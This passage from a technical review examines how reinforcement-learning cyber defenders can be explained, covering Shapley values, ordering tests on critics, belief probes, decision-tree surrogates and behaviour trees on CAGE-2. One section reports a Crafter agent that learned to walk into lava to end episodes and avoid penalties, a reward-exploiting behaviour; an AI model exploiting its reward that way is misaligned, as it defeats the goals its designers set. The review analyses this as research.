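In the standard task, the best lookahead matched the best earlier methods, and one step of lookahead did nearly as well as the slowest setting. The base policy was also much closer to the full method than in the testbed, so its table would have been a better guide to the defender's performance. When the decoys failed, only the slower searches kept the cost below 40. A quick decision may therefore be good enough until conditions change, and an operator would need to know when to allow more time.

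### Variation between PPO runs

In the testbed's stable scenario, PPO had the lowest average cost by a small margin, but its standard deviation over five runs was 9.3, compared with 0.45 for the best lookahead setting. Hammar and colleagues often had to restart PPO with different random seeds before they found an effective policy. They think different training runs tend to settle on different local optima, which are policies that small changes can't improve. The average is therefore a poor forecast of the cost to expect for an organisation that trains and deploys a single network.

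On CAGE-2, standard PPO had a mean cost of 280 with a standard deviation of 114, while the Cardiff entry, which also uses PPO, had a mean of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This gap is much larger than any difference between the Cardiff entry and the search methods, so the poor baseline reflects how PPO was set up more than PPO in general.

The choice of inputs explains part of the problem. When Hammar and colleagues gave standard PPO the states sampled by the particle filter instead of the latest observation, its mean cost fell from 280 to 119, though the standard deviation was still 58.

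Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, got better results with a more compact summary. They emulated an industrial plant with three supervisory computers and two water tanks, and modelled it with 7,500 states. Their filter uses 500 particles. It gives PPO the probability of each possible condition of each computer and tank, along with the probabilities of the attacker's last action. An operator can read these few dozen numbers, but the network that turns them into actions is still opaque. The summary also loses some information, such as whether two computers are likely to be compromised together.

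Against all three scripted attackers in simulation, PPO with these probabilities reached lower costs than PPO with raw traffic counts, and its results varied less. It also came close to a PPO defender that could see the true state, and outperformed a readable threshold rule based on expected costs. PPO tended to do better with only the latest traffic counts than with the last four sets, so more history did not replace a belief. On the emulated plant, PPO with beliefs still did best among the defenders that could not see the true state, but its costs were higher than in simulation. Le and Stadler expected this increase because the training model only approximates the plant.

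### Searching without a table

*Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024) presents C-POMCP, which runs a new search at every step instead of using a table. The search starts from a particle filter and builds a tree of possible futures that branches on the defender's actions and the observations that could follow. It runs more simulations on branches that have done well so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. When time runs out, C-POMCP takes the action with the best average result.

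A causal model of CAGE-2, which records which parts of the system affect which others, keeps the tree small. Using this model and the current belief, C-POMCP skips actions that it works out cannot help:

- starting a decoy that is already running
- cleaning a host that is clean according to the belief
- analysing a host, or placing decoys on it, when it is already compromised according to the belief

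Skipping these actions removes about 90–95% of the search tree. With 30 seconds per decision, C-POMCP lost 13.3 points against B-line, while the same search without the causal model lost 29.5.

An analyst can read and dispute these exclusions, but they depend on the particle filter. If the filter has lost track of an intruder and every particle represents a host as clean, the search excludes restoring that host. C-POMCP also provides no value function to review in advance, because it estimates values only for the futures it searches.

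Hammar and colleagues prove that C-POMCP's choices converge to optimal ones as the number of particles and the search time grow without limit, provided the method identifies exactly which actions can be skipped. They show that identifying these actions is PSPACE-hard, so the program uses an approximation that is exact only if the simple strategy guiding its simulations is already optimal. No actual run meets these conditions, and the theorem does not bound the error for a search of 5 or 30 seconds.

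The search did work well on a changed network. When the layout within the user and enterprise zones was randomized in each episode, C-POMCP still lost 13.3 points, while the Cardiff entry's loss rose from 13.7 to 429. The Cardiff policy had apparently learned one particular layout. C-POMCP had the advantage of a simulator of each new layout, which a real defender would have only with an up-to-date inventory of the network.

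C-POMCP and the table method both need a model or simulator, and a wrong one can mislead either. *Online Incident Response Planning under Model Misspecification through Bayesian Learning* (Hammar and Li, 2025) addresses this by combining a rounded belief grid with Bayesian updating. The table's error bound also assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defender. *Scalable Solutions to Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games Through Belief Aggregation* (Hammar and Alpcan, 2026) proves an error bound for aggregation in games against an opponent. Its method matched HSVI on small benchmark games and reached near-optimal solutions up to 79% faster. It also handled larger games, but these results don't yet show that the bound would be tight enough to certify a defender for a network the size of CAGE-2.

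## What do tests on a trained value network reveal?

Belief tables and tree searches need a model of the computer network they defend. Many learned defenders come only as a file of trained weights, without such a model. Anyone who has the file can still experiment on it by hiding an input, changing one fact or looking for patterns in the hidden units. But these experiments can produce an explanation that is plausible, meaning it matches what a security analyst expects, without being faithful to what the trained network computes. For example, "It isolated the server because of the intruder" is a plausible explanation of almost any isolation.

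### Removing an input

The simplest test is to remove part of the observation and measure how much worse the defender does. Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried this on early CAGE-2 defenders in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO specialists against the B-line and Meander attackers, then removed one kind of information at a time: the attacker's access to each host, signs of scanning, or whether the defender's last action had succeeded.

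The Meander specialist normally lost 17.7 points over 100 steps. It lost 44.7 without the scanning information and 781 without the access information. Two B-line specialists, which received their observations in different formats, normally lost 14.4 and 13.0 points. Without information on whether their last action had worked, they lost 30.4 and 40.6.

These policies clearly depend on the information, but a fixed rule that restores any host whose access bits are set would fail in the same way, without estimating what the attacker might do next. The failures therefore don't establish Foley and colleagues' further conclusion that the defenders were "aware" of the need to remove attackers from hosts.

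It is also unclear what "removing" an input means. In CAGE-2's encoding, two zeros in the access bits mean no access, so if the experimenter sets the bits to zero, the defender receives a false report that every host is clean. Some of the 781 points may then measure how badly the defender copes with false reports rather than how much weight it normally gives to access.

### Dividing the credit

Foley and colleagues also used SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the network's inputs, and the result is the difference between its output for the actual observation and its output for a reference observation. Starting from the reference, the method switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is switched,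 taken over every possible order of switching. The values add up to the whole difference. With 52 bits there are about 4.5 quadrillion combinations to evaluate, so in practice the method has to approximate.

SHAP ranked access first and scanning second for all the specialists. In the removal test, however, the scores of one of the B-line specialists fell most clearly without the scanning information. Both results can be right, because a removal test reflects mistakes that build up over a whole episode, while SHAP is applied to one output at a time.

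A more serious problem is that security alerts tend to arrive together. Suppose two sensors monitor the server in the running example and always give the same reading. The expected cost of waiting is 0.545 after an alert and 0.045 after a quiet step, so an alert adds 0.50. The training data contain no cases where the sensors disagree, so the critic's output for such a case could be anything. The three critics below give identical estimates for every observation that can occur.

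| Critic | Estimate if only sensor 1 alerts | Estimate if only sensor 2 alerts | Shapley value, sensor 1 | Shapley value, sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses sensor 1 only | 0.545 | 0.045 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Averages the two | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Erratic when they disagree | 2.045 | 0.045 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

An alert from sensor 2 does not make the critic's estimate more favourable for any observation the defender will receive, though an analyst would conclude from the last row that it does. The −0.75 comes entirely from the estimate of 2.045 for an impossible reading.

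Another version of the method fills in the missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. This avoids impossible readings, but the credit each sensor receives then depends on the data as much as on the network. Because each sensor's reading predicts the other's, the two receive equal credit even when the critic does not use sensor 2.

Both problems can arise in CAGE-2. A host's four bits allow 16 patterns, but Le and Stadler's model of the task gives each host only six possible readings. Treating each host's bits as a single input would rule out the impossible patterns but would not address correlations between hosts, which are strong because an intruder moves from one machine to the next.

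### Changing one fact

An expected-ordering test checks whether a value network, or critic, ranks situations as an expert would. The tester edits copies of real situations so that they differ in one or two facts. An expert ranks the copies from best to worst, and the tester counts how often the critic's values follow that ranking. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) applies this test to the critic of a PPO agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 tasks, and gains or loses 0.1 points with each unit of health.

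In Crafter, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. A critic that had only associated diamonds with reward would raise its estimate whenever one came into view, even if the agent had no pickaxe. To test for this, Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each situation, with and without the diamond and with and without the pickaxe. The version with both should have the highest value, and the critic ranked it highest in 95.6% of 3,483 situations, compared with the 25% expected from random ordering.

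| Expected ordering | Situations | Critic agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe above the other three combinations | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe above the other three combinations | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Ripe plant above unripe plant | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Nearby water adds most value when the agent is both thirsty and in poor health | 9,473 | 82.3% |

This is better evidence than a list of important inputs, because the diamond rule concerns a combination of facts and the critic could easily have got it wrong. It is still fairly narrow, because all the diamond situations came from the moment just before the agent successfully mined one. The test therefore shows that the critic recognises a reward within reach, but not that it can plan a route to a distant diamond. Naderi and colleagues tested a single training run. They also replaced the missing diamonds with stone, which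 the agent can mine too, so the edit changed slightly more than one fact.

The same approach uncovered a shortcut. The agent has no memory, and the critic seems to use the inventory as a record of which rewards the agent has already collected. In 89.1% of 10,000 episodes, giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the critic's estimate in both early and late situations.

The shortcut complicates other orderings. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the critic usually gave a lower value to stone with the pickaxe than to stone without it. An expert would mark that as a mistake, but in normal play an agent without a pickaxe can still earn the reward for making one. The critic's ordering may therefore be reasonable for a state that the edit made misleading. An ordering can fail because of a problem with the critic, the edit or the expert's judgement.

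A correct ordering also doesn't show that the values are the right size. The linear-quadratic critic with a curvature of 16.7 instead of 1.11 would pass any test of whether larger deviations get worse values.

Repeating an ordering test on copies of the network saved during training shows roughly when the critic learned a rule. In Crafter, agreement with the diamond ordering rose as the agent learned to mine diamonds. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) also follows Q-values through training, though for simulated attackers. It reports that a common way of prioritising past experiences can harm learning in large networks without this showing in the overall scores.

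### Agents that ended their own episodes

In 69.0% of 10,000 Crafter episodes, the agent walked into lava, which ends the episode. This could give it a higher total reward than staying alive once it has completed the tasks within its reach, because it then has little left to gain and can still lose points. It loses 0.9 points if it starves from full health, but none if it walks into lava.

Naderi and colleagues link the agent's entry into lava to negative value estimates. Just before the agent entered the lava, the critic's estimate was below zero in 71.8% of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly exhausted in 99.2%. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the estimate was negative at other times. A PPO critic doesn't choose actions, so its negative estimates can't have directly caused the agent to enter the lava. At most, they reflect an incentive that shaped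 the actor during training.

Changing the reward gave stronger evidence. A new agent trained with a 2-point penalty for dying stopped entering lava and did much better on the two hardest tasks.

A network defender could learn something similar if one of its actions stopped further penalties, as isolating the server does in the multi-step version of the one-server example. CAGE episodes run for a fixed number of steps, so no action can stop the penalties by ending the episode early.

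### Three orderings for a network defender

The orderings below illustrate how the method could carry over to network defence and are not results from a trained defender. The numbers are one-step costs from the running example, where higher means worse.

| Situations to compare | Expected order of cost | Likely fault if the critic disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The same server after no alerts, one alert and two alerts | Rising: 0.10, 0.55, 1 | The critic ignores earlier alerts |
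| Two alerts with a rebuild of the server between them, and two alerts without one | Lower with the rebuild: 0.55 against 1 | The memory doesn't clear |
| Strong evidence of an intruder on an enterprise server, or none, with the route to the operational server open or blocked | Highest with the evidence and an open route | The critic doesn't combine the two facts |

The memoryless critic described earlier would fail the first test at once.

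Partial observability makes these tests harder than in Crafter. The tester can edit only the evidence the defender receives, not the intruder itself. If the defender has memory, the edit also has to fit the whole history. For example, if the tester adds an alert at step 5, the defender might have acted differently at step 6, which would make the rest of the record inconsistent.

A simulator can avoid this by rerunning the episode from the point of the change. It can also run each version forward many times to measure the actual costs, which would check both the expert's ranking and the critic's.

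### Looking for a belief in the hidden units

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) tested whether a recurrent network's unlabelled memory comes to contain the belief. They trained recurrent Q-networks on small tasks where they could calculate or closely approximate the correct belief. They then used a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between the hidden units and the belief, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

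In one task, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a corridor 50 steps long, and has to remember it. There are 102 combinations of position and direction, so a perfect memory would hold log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The best agents' memories held about 6.5 bits. No agent with less than 5 bits in memory earned the highest possible reward, and across agents and stages of training, reward correlated with the information in memory at 0.82. The correlation was weaker in the other tasks, between 0.53 and 0.60.

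The training did not require the networks to represent a belief, so this is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find one inside a trained defender. The result covers only Q-networks. Lambrechts and colleagues expected a similar result for actors and critics but left testing this to later work.

A network's memory can have high mutual information with the belief b even if the network has not calculated b. A memory that only stored every alert and quiet step would contain all the information in b, because b can be calculated from that record. A powerful enough probe would do that calculation itself, which would make it look as if the network had done it.

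A probe can also find information that the network does not use. Lambrechts and colleagues added four randomly drifting quantities that had no effect on the reward to the corridor task. The network's memory held less information about these quantities as training went on, but still more than it held about the corridor, partly because there was much more to know about them. Ranking the memory's contents by how much information they carried would therefore put the irrelevant quantities first.

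Testing whether the defender uses a belief requires an intervention. If a probe finds a pattern of activity that seems to represent the belief, the investigator can change the pattern and see whether the action changes too. In the running example, moving the represented belief from 0.109 to 0.424 should switch the action from waiting to isolating. If the action stays the same, the defender isn't using that pattern, however accurately the probe decodes the belief from it. If the action does change, the result should be interpreted with some care, since the edited activity may be unlike anything the network produces in normal operation.

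*Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a team that recorded the activity of individual neurons in a cyber-defence network, matched it to observations, and identified which neurons mattered for which actions. The later neurons had discarded some of the observations, so the team asked whether the network had kept all the information it needed.

### Explanations as a training target

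An explanation produced after training can reveal that a network relies on the wrong evidence, but it can't correct the network. *DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) therefore makes explanations part of the training. Its system turns computer logs into a provenance graph, a record of which programs started, read or contacted what. One network summarises the graph, a second estimates which stage the attack has reached, and a PPO policy chooses the response.

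Each explanation consists of the part of the graph that best supports the estimated stage, the moments that most influenced the estimate, and the internal features the chosen action is most sensitive to. Training penalises the policy when its sensitivities don't match the evidence from the graph, and gives a small reward for a high "explanation confidence" score.

Phan and Bauschert tested the system on an emulated company network under scripted multi-stage attacks and averaged the results over ten runs. The comparison system, DeepStage, has the same design but was trained without explanations. For the last three rows, they added explanations to DeepStage after training.

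| Measure | DeepStage | DeepXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attack stages (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| Attacks stopped before the critical stages | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of graph elements in the explanation | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The rise in explanation confidence means little, because the training rewards that score directly. At least 0.36 of the 0.86 score is also guaranteed, because 40% of the score measures how much of the graph's total importance the explanation retains, and the system always retains at least 90%.

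Fidelity is more informative, and it does measure faithfulness. It is the drop in the system's confidence in its prediction when the elements named in the explanation are removed, though, as with other removal tests, it is uncertain what removal does to the network. The part of the explanation that concerns the action is harder to use because it refers to unlabelled features of a recurrent memory.

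The better defence results seem to come at least partly from the explanation terms. Without the penalty for mismatched sensitivities, the F1 score fell from 0.915 to 0.900. Phan and Bauschert think the penalty steers the policy towards causes rather than coincidences. But any mild constraint on the policy's sensitivities might have helped, which they could test by training a version whose sensitivities have to match an arbitrary pattern.

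A follow-up paper, *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026), uses a language model to turn these explanations into incident reports. It reports a "faithfulness" of 0.92, compared with 0.68 for the same language model without the structured prompts and checks. Faithfulness here is the share of claims in an incident report that match the explanation system's output. If that output misrepresents the defender, an incident report can score 1 and repeat the error. The system accepts any incident report that scores at least 0.8, so up to a fifth of the claims in an accepted one may not match the output.

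Neither evaluation involved analysts, although analysts are the intended readers of both systems' output.

### A score that decides whether to act

Explanations can also control whether a defender may act. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) describes a system with two Q-learning policies. One aims to stop threats, and the other, which is more cautious, is rewarded for opposing unjustified responses. A causal model learned from past data limits both policies to steps that follow from the evidence so far, so neither can jump from a first alert to a disruptive response.

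At each step the system calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score, or ETS, between 0 and 1:

ETS = w₁ × clarity + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × confidence

The weights add up to 1. If the score falls below a set threshold, or the two policies disagree too much, the decision goes to a person.

Clarity is higher when a few inputs account for most of the decision, while completeness is higher when credit is spread over a more diverse set of inputs. A change in the explanation can therefore raise one and lower the other, and the total score may barely change. Completeness also depends on how many similar situations occurred in training. The score could therefore help detect unfamiliar conditions, but it does not measure the quality of the explanation alone.

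Zhang and colleagues tested the whole system on CICIoT2023, a labelled dataset of normal and malicious traffic from internet-connected devices. The system caught 96.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless cases, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three existing detectors. The false-alarm rate rose to 59.4% without the causal model and to 21.2% without the cautious policy.

These results measure only detection, because a fixed dataset doesn't change when the system responds. The reported precision of 99.7% also depends on how common attacks are. Together with the other rates, it implies that about 86% of the test cases were attacks. If only 1% were attacks, the same system's precision would be about 35%, so roughly two out of three alarms would be false.

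The evidence for the ETS itself is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues removed the causal model and each policy in turn to measure its contribution, but did not do the same for the score. They report that a high ETS goes with strong evidence and with agreement between the policies. Agreement is one of the inputs to the score, so some relationship between the two is built in. A useful test would compare how often the system's decisions were wrong above and below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues leave tests with people to future work, including how long analysts take to decide and how often they overrule the system.

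### What analysts need

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD), funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, has focused more on the people who would use the explanations. Frazer-Nash leads one of the programme's two research tracks, and its newsletter *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2023) reports that the track had commissioned 61 projects and committed over £15 million by October 2023. Several of these projects concerned explanation, including an 18-month project that aimed to build defenders whose behaviour and causal explanations would make sense to operators and planners.

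Revell, who led the part of the programme that included much of this work, describes a dashboard that explains actions to analysts by replaying the scenario, showing Shapley values, and splitting the reward into its components. The team found that following a defender step by step and reviewing an incident afterwards need different displays. "Anecdotal and user-based evaluations" suggested that analysts also need to see the context and the available remedies. This is useful design advice, but it is weak evidence that the explanations work, because Revell gives no number of participants and no measure of whether their decisions improved. The team also found the explanations useful for debugging during development, when the reader already knows the network well.

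Other ARCD projects found drawbacks that a dashboard may not show. One produced a model based on readable logical rules, with a clear interface, but the model was poor at identifying malicious insiders. Another studied how an attacker might use a system's explanations to reconstruct its training data. The project's countermeasures increased the error in the attacker's reconstruction by an average of 33%, which makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. A defence team may therefore have to restrict who sees its system's explanations.

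Revell also warns evaluators to separate the quality of an agent from the quality of its explanations. Analysts may like an explanation because the defender made a good decision, or reject an accurate one because the decision was bad. Evaluators could address this by showing analysts both sound defenders and deliberately faulty ones. Faithful explanations should make analysts more willing to rely on the sound defenders and quicker to overrule the faulty ones, whereas merely plausible explanations would make them trust both.

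## Can the learned policy be turned into rules that a person can read?

A set of rules would tell an analyst what the defender will do next time, which an explanation of one response doesn't. A security team could also review the rules as it reviews a playbook. One way to get such rules is to train a neural network and then fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. The other is to train a readable policy from the start. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a decision tree fitted to a network performs poorly if no tree matches the network well, and that methods for learning trees directly could not then make full use of neural networks.

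A surrogate's errors mislead the reader if it is used only to explain the network's decisions, but they become errors in the defence if it replaces the network.

### Fitting a tree to a trained network

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the observation, such as whether a particular host shows signs of compromise, and each path through the questions ends in an action. To extract a tree, a developer runs the defender's trained neural network for many episodes and records each observation with the action chosen. A standard algorithm then picks the questions that best separate the actions. The developer measures how often the tree and the neural network choose the same action, which is called agreement or fidelity.

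These recordings are not enough if the tree is going to act on its own. Sooner or later it will choose differently from the network and reach a situation that the network would have avoided, so the recordings will have no examples of it. A method called DAGGER lets the tree act, records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches, and refits the tree with the new examples.

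Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to this procedure. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses the network's Q-function to calculate the gap between the best and worst actions in each situation, and samples situations with large gaps more often. In the one-server example, the gaps in one-step cost would be:

| What the agent has observed | Cost of waiting | Cost of isolating | Weight |
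|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One alert | 0.55 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Two alerts | 2.12 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Two alerts, then a quiet step | 1.23 | 1 | 0.23 |

A PPO defender has no Q-function, so VIPER uses the log-probability of each action instead. The weight then measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may differ from how much harm the wrong action would do. Most cyber-defence agents use PPO, so most attempts to apply VIPER to them would have this limitation.

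VIPER's trees played Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth the size of DAGGER's. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove properties of trees more easily than of neural networks. A tree with several hundred nodes may be suitable for such proofs but still too large for a person to review.

### What 98% agreement can hide

A CAGE-4 episode has 500 steps, so a surrogate with 98% agreement leaves 10 of an agent's choices per episode unexplained. Those may well be the important ones, because a defender's most drastic actions are often rare. KEEP's five agents have 2,500 steps between them per episode and make about 77 Restores, so a tree that missed every Restore could still match KEEP on 97% of steps.

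The same thing can happen in the one-server example. Suppose 500 steps from many short episodes include 55 alerts (11%), and one alert in five is a second alert, as before. The agent isolates the server only after the 11 second alerts. A tree that always waits would agree with the agent on 97.8% of the steps, but its 11 mistakes would add about 12.3 to the expected cost. A tree that instead made 11 mistakes by isolating the server after first alerts would have the same agreement but add only 5.0.

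Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap can be far larger. They construct a problem in which a policy that differs from the best policy on only a tiny share of steps earns no reward, while another that differs on a substantial share earns almost the maximum.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) found a similar mismatch after fitting decision trees and two kinds of regression to networks trained on three games. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the tree agreed with a DQN network on 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Logistic regression agreed on 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of the network's return. Neither surrogate is a faithful copy, and the regression is also misleading as an explanation of the network because it scores nearly twice as well. In two other cases, the network had learned to take the same action at every step, so the surrogates matched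 it trivially.

Trees did much better in the two Atari games, where they kept at least 98.9% of the return of the networks that used more than one action. But a person would have trouble reading them, because Qian and colleagues print only the top three levels of each tree, although the scores come from the full trees. The rules also use unnamed features that a network extracted from the screen, such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81". The study asked 50 people to work out which action a printed tree would choose, which tests whether they can follow the tree but not whether they can predict the original network.

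CAGE-2's 52 input bits have meanings, so a decision tree built on them would avoid the problem of unnamed features. Defenders that work on networks of any size are harder to imitate with a tree. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained such a defender in simulation and tested it on 37 virtual machines. Its policy depends on the types of machines and how they are connected, not on their names. The decision tree they fitted to it took specific machines as inputs, so it did not fully represent the general policy. They suggest that inductive logic programming might extract general rules, but have not tried it.

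Their study also included a readable, handwritten rule, which was to respond to every alert. The best learned defender had lower average costs than this rule against both versions of the attacker, with and without simulated users. But against the attacker that explored less, doing nothing had lower costs than either. The rule was simple enough that anyone could have predicted it would respond to false alarms.

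### A tree for one starting point

A surrogate can show what the defender is likely to do next from its present situation, rather than summarise the whole policy. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) build such a surrogate, a tree, by simulation. They start many simulations, either from the same situation or from situations sampled from the defender's belief, and take the network's first action in all of them. After one step, they group the simulations by the action the network would take next, and repeat this for each group. Each node in the tree shows an action, the probability of reaching it and an estimate of its value.

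One of their tests is a network-defence task with four local networks, each with ten workstations and an application server, and a separate server for secure data. The defender can scan a whole local network, which detects each compromised machine only with some probability, or check and clean a single machine. It receives a large penalty if the attacker reaches the data server. Mern and colleagues trained a Rainbow DQN defender and drew the first three layers of its tree. In most cases the defender kept scanning the first local network, and it cleaned a workstation only after a scan found malware.

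An analyst who saw that could object that the other three networks were going unwatched. But the tree covers only what can follow from one starting point, and an intrusion that began elsewhere would need a new tree. Mern and colleagues also give no figure for how closely the tree matched the defender in this task. In a vaccine-planning task, using the trees lowered the score by 1.6%, compared with 23.0% for LIME, an established method that fits a simple linear model around one situation. In a grid maze, using the trees with the standard settings lowered the score by 4.4%.

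At each step in these tests, the original network chose among the actions that the tree allowed. The scores therefore show that restricting the network to those actions did little harm, but they don't establish that a person could have predicted its choices from the tree.

The tree also covers rare events poorly. In the vaccine task, Mern and colleagues simulated 2,000 copies and stopped extending any branch with fewer than 250. In the one-server example, the chance of two alerts in the first two steps is 1.7%, or about 34 copies in 2,000. With those settings, the tree could show nothing beyond the response to the second alert.

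### Behaviour trees for CAGE-2

A behaviour tree is a way of organising a program, and is common in robotics and computer games. At every step, control passes down from the root through the nodes, and each node it reaches returns "success", "failure" or "running". A "sequence" node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a "fallback" node tries them in order until one succeeds. The nodes at the ends of the branches check conditions or take actions.

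Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a CAGE-2 defender this way. They defined the kinds of node by hand, such as "select strategy" and "get mitigating action", and arranged them using genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates from a population of trees. They tested the candidates in a simplified game about stopping a fire from spreading through a ten-node network. The best one scored exactly the same as an expert-designed tree.

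| Part of the defender | How it was made | Readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of node | By hand | Yes |
| Arrangement of nodes | Genetic programming | Yes |
| Choice of decoy | Fixed greedy rule | Yes |
| Choice of response | Two PPO networks, one for each scripted attacker | No |
| Detection of a change in the attacker's strategy | Recurrent network | No |

In the test, the attacker started with the Meander script and switched to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. The defender lost 19.56 points on average, 39% less than the Cardiff entry's 32.03. A version that was notified of the switch directly by the simulator lost 17.84.

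The readable parts probably contribute little to the improvement. The Cardiff entry identifies the attacker only once, at the start, whereas the behaviour-tree defender uses a recurrent network to detect a switch. Against attackers that did not switch, the behaviour-tree defender did slightly worse than the Cardiff entry. Adding the same detector to the Cardiff entry without a behaviour tree would show how much the tree contributes, but Potteiger and colleagues do not report that test.

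The tree gives an operator a useful log. It could show, for example, that the defender has switched to its B-line strategy, chosen to mitigate, and restored an enterprise server. Neural networks decide when to switch and which server to restore, so the log would not explain those choices. Later versions of the tree add a node that monitors for unfamiliar conditions.

*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, June 2026) added nodes that use two successive observations, and the defender's action between them, to infer what the attacker has probably just done and to which target. Inference accuracy at the level of the exact host was 95.3% against B-line, 77.7% against Meander and 83.8% against the attacker that switches. At the subnet level, it was at least 95.8% against all three.

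A statement such as "the attacker has just exploited enterprise server 0" is much more useful to an analyst than a value of −3. But at 77.7% accuracy per step, the chance of getting five steps in a row right would be only 28% if errors were independent, so a reconstruction of Meander's route would often contain a mistake. The new nodes are also deep neural networks, and they learned from records of the attacker's true actions, which a defender would not have on a real network. The defender does not yet use the inferences to choose its responses. Samaddar and colleagues leave that to future work.

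The same research group has since used a behaviour tree to train attackers. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) extends the CAGE-2 attacker so that it can flood machines with traffic and use a stealthy exploit that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. A hand-designed tree rewards the attacker for each stage of a plan, which is to flood at least three machines as a distraction, break into an enterprise server, and then take over and disrupt the operational server.

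With both abilities, the trained attacker disrupted that server on 63% of steps against a version of KEEP, which lost 894.1 points. After further training against this attacker, KEEP lost 39.7 points to it and almost entirely prevented the disruption, but its losses against B-line rose from 14.9 to 21.2. A reviewer can read the attack plan that guided this training, but the defender is still a neural network.

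### Trees trained from the start

Training a tree directly avoids the question of whether it matches a network, because the tree is the policy. The difficulty is that neural-network training works by small adjustments, and a yes-or-no question changes abruptly. A differentiable decision tree therefore replaces each question with a soft split. The share of weight that goes down one branch is

g = σ(α(w · x − c))

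Here x is the observation, w is a list of weights on its features, c is a threshold, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the split sharper. Every path contributes to the final choice in proportion to its weight.

Soft splits are harder to read than they look. Suppose a tree for the one-server example had a single split on the belief b, with a threshold of 0.2 and an α of 10. A reader would probably take it to mean "isolate above 0.2", but at b = 0.246 the branch for isolating would get only 61% of the weight, and the branch for waiting the other 39%.

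Each split can also depend on many features at once. *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation* (Yang, 2026) adds a term to the training objective that favours splits dominated by a few features. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with 14 inputs, the term reduced the effective number of features per split from 9.46 to 1.96. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the number fell from 2.94 to 1.62. The trees still succeeded in every final test episode of the runs that Yang reports in detail. The evidence is preliminary, since Yang ran only two random seeds per game and did not test a security task.

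Yang trained these trees with PPO, and the critic was still an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers. A defender built this way would let an operator see which readings lead to isolation, but not how much damage the critic predicts from waiting, because only the policy is readable.

The critic's faults can also carry over into a readable policy. In Gözel's control problem, the policy was a single readable number, and a faulty critic still pushed it far from its best value.

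### Rules that need a memory

In the one-server example, the tree that always waits is the best possible imitation of the agent if the tree's only input is the current reading. The agent counts alerts and waits at four out of five, so "wait" is the most accurate rule for an alert, and neither more careful fitting nor more levels would improve the tree. An analyst who read it would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores alerts.

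Better inputs solve the problem in this example. A tree that takes the belief b as input can reproduce the agent's policy exactly with a single test of whether b is above 0.2. A slightly larger tree could do the same using the numbers of alerts and quiet steps so far. For a full network, someone has to decide which parts of the history to include, and if the defender relies on anything left out, the tree can't show it.

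In *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) keep the policy's memory separate and readable. Their policies have a small number of modes. A decision tree describes what the agent does within a mode, and a Mealy machine, a diagram of the modes and the events that connect them, describes when it switches. Converting a policy to this form does not make it worse.

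For the one-server example, two modes come close to the right rule. In the first mode, the agent always waits, and an alert moves it to the second. In the second, it waits after a quiet step and isolates the server after an alert. These rules are short, but they ignore how many quiet steps have passed. After two alerts and two quiet steps, the belief is only 0.127 and waiting is the better choice, but the two-mode agent would have isolated the server if the second alert came last. More modes would correct this but also make the diagram larger.

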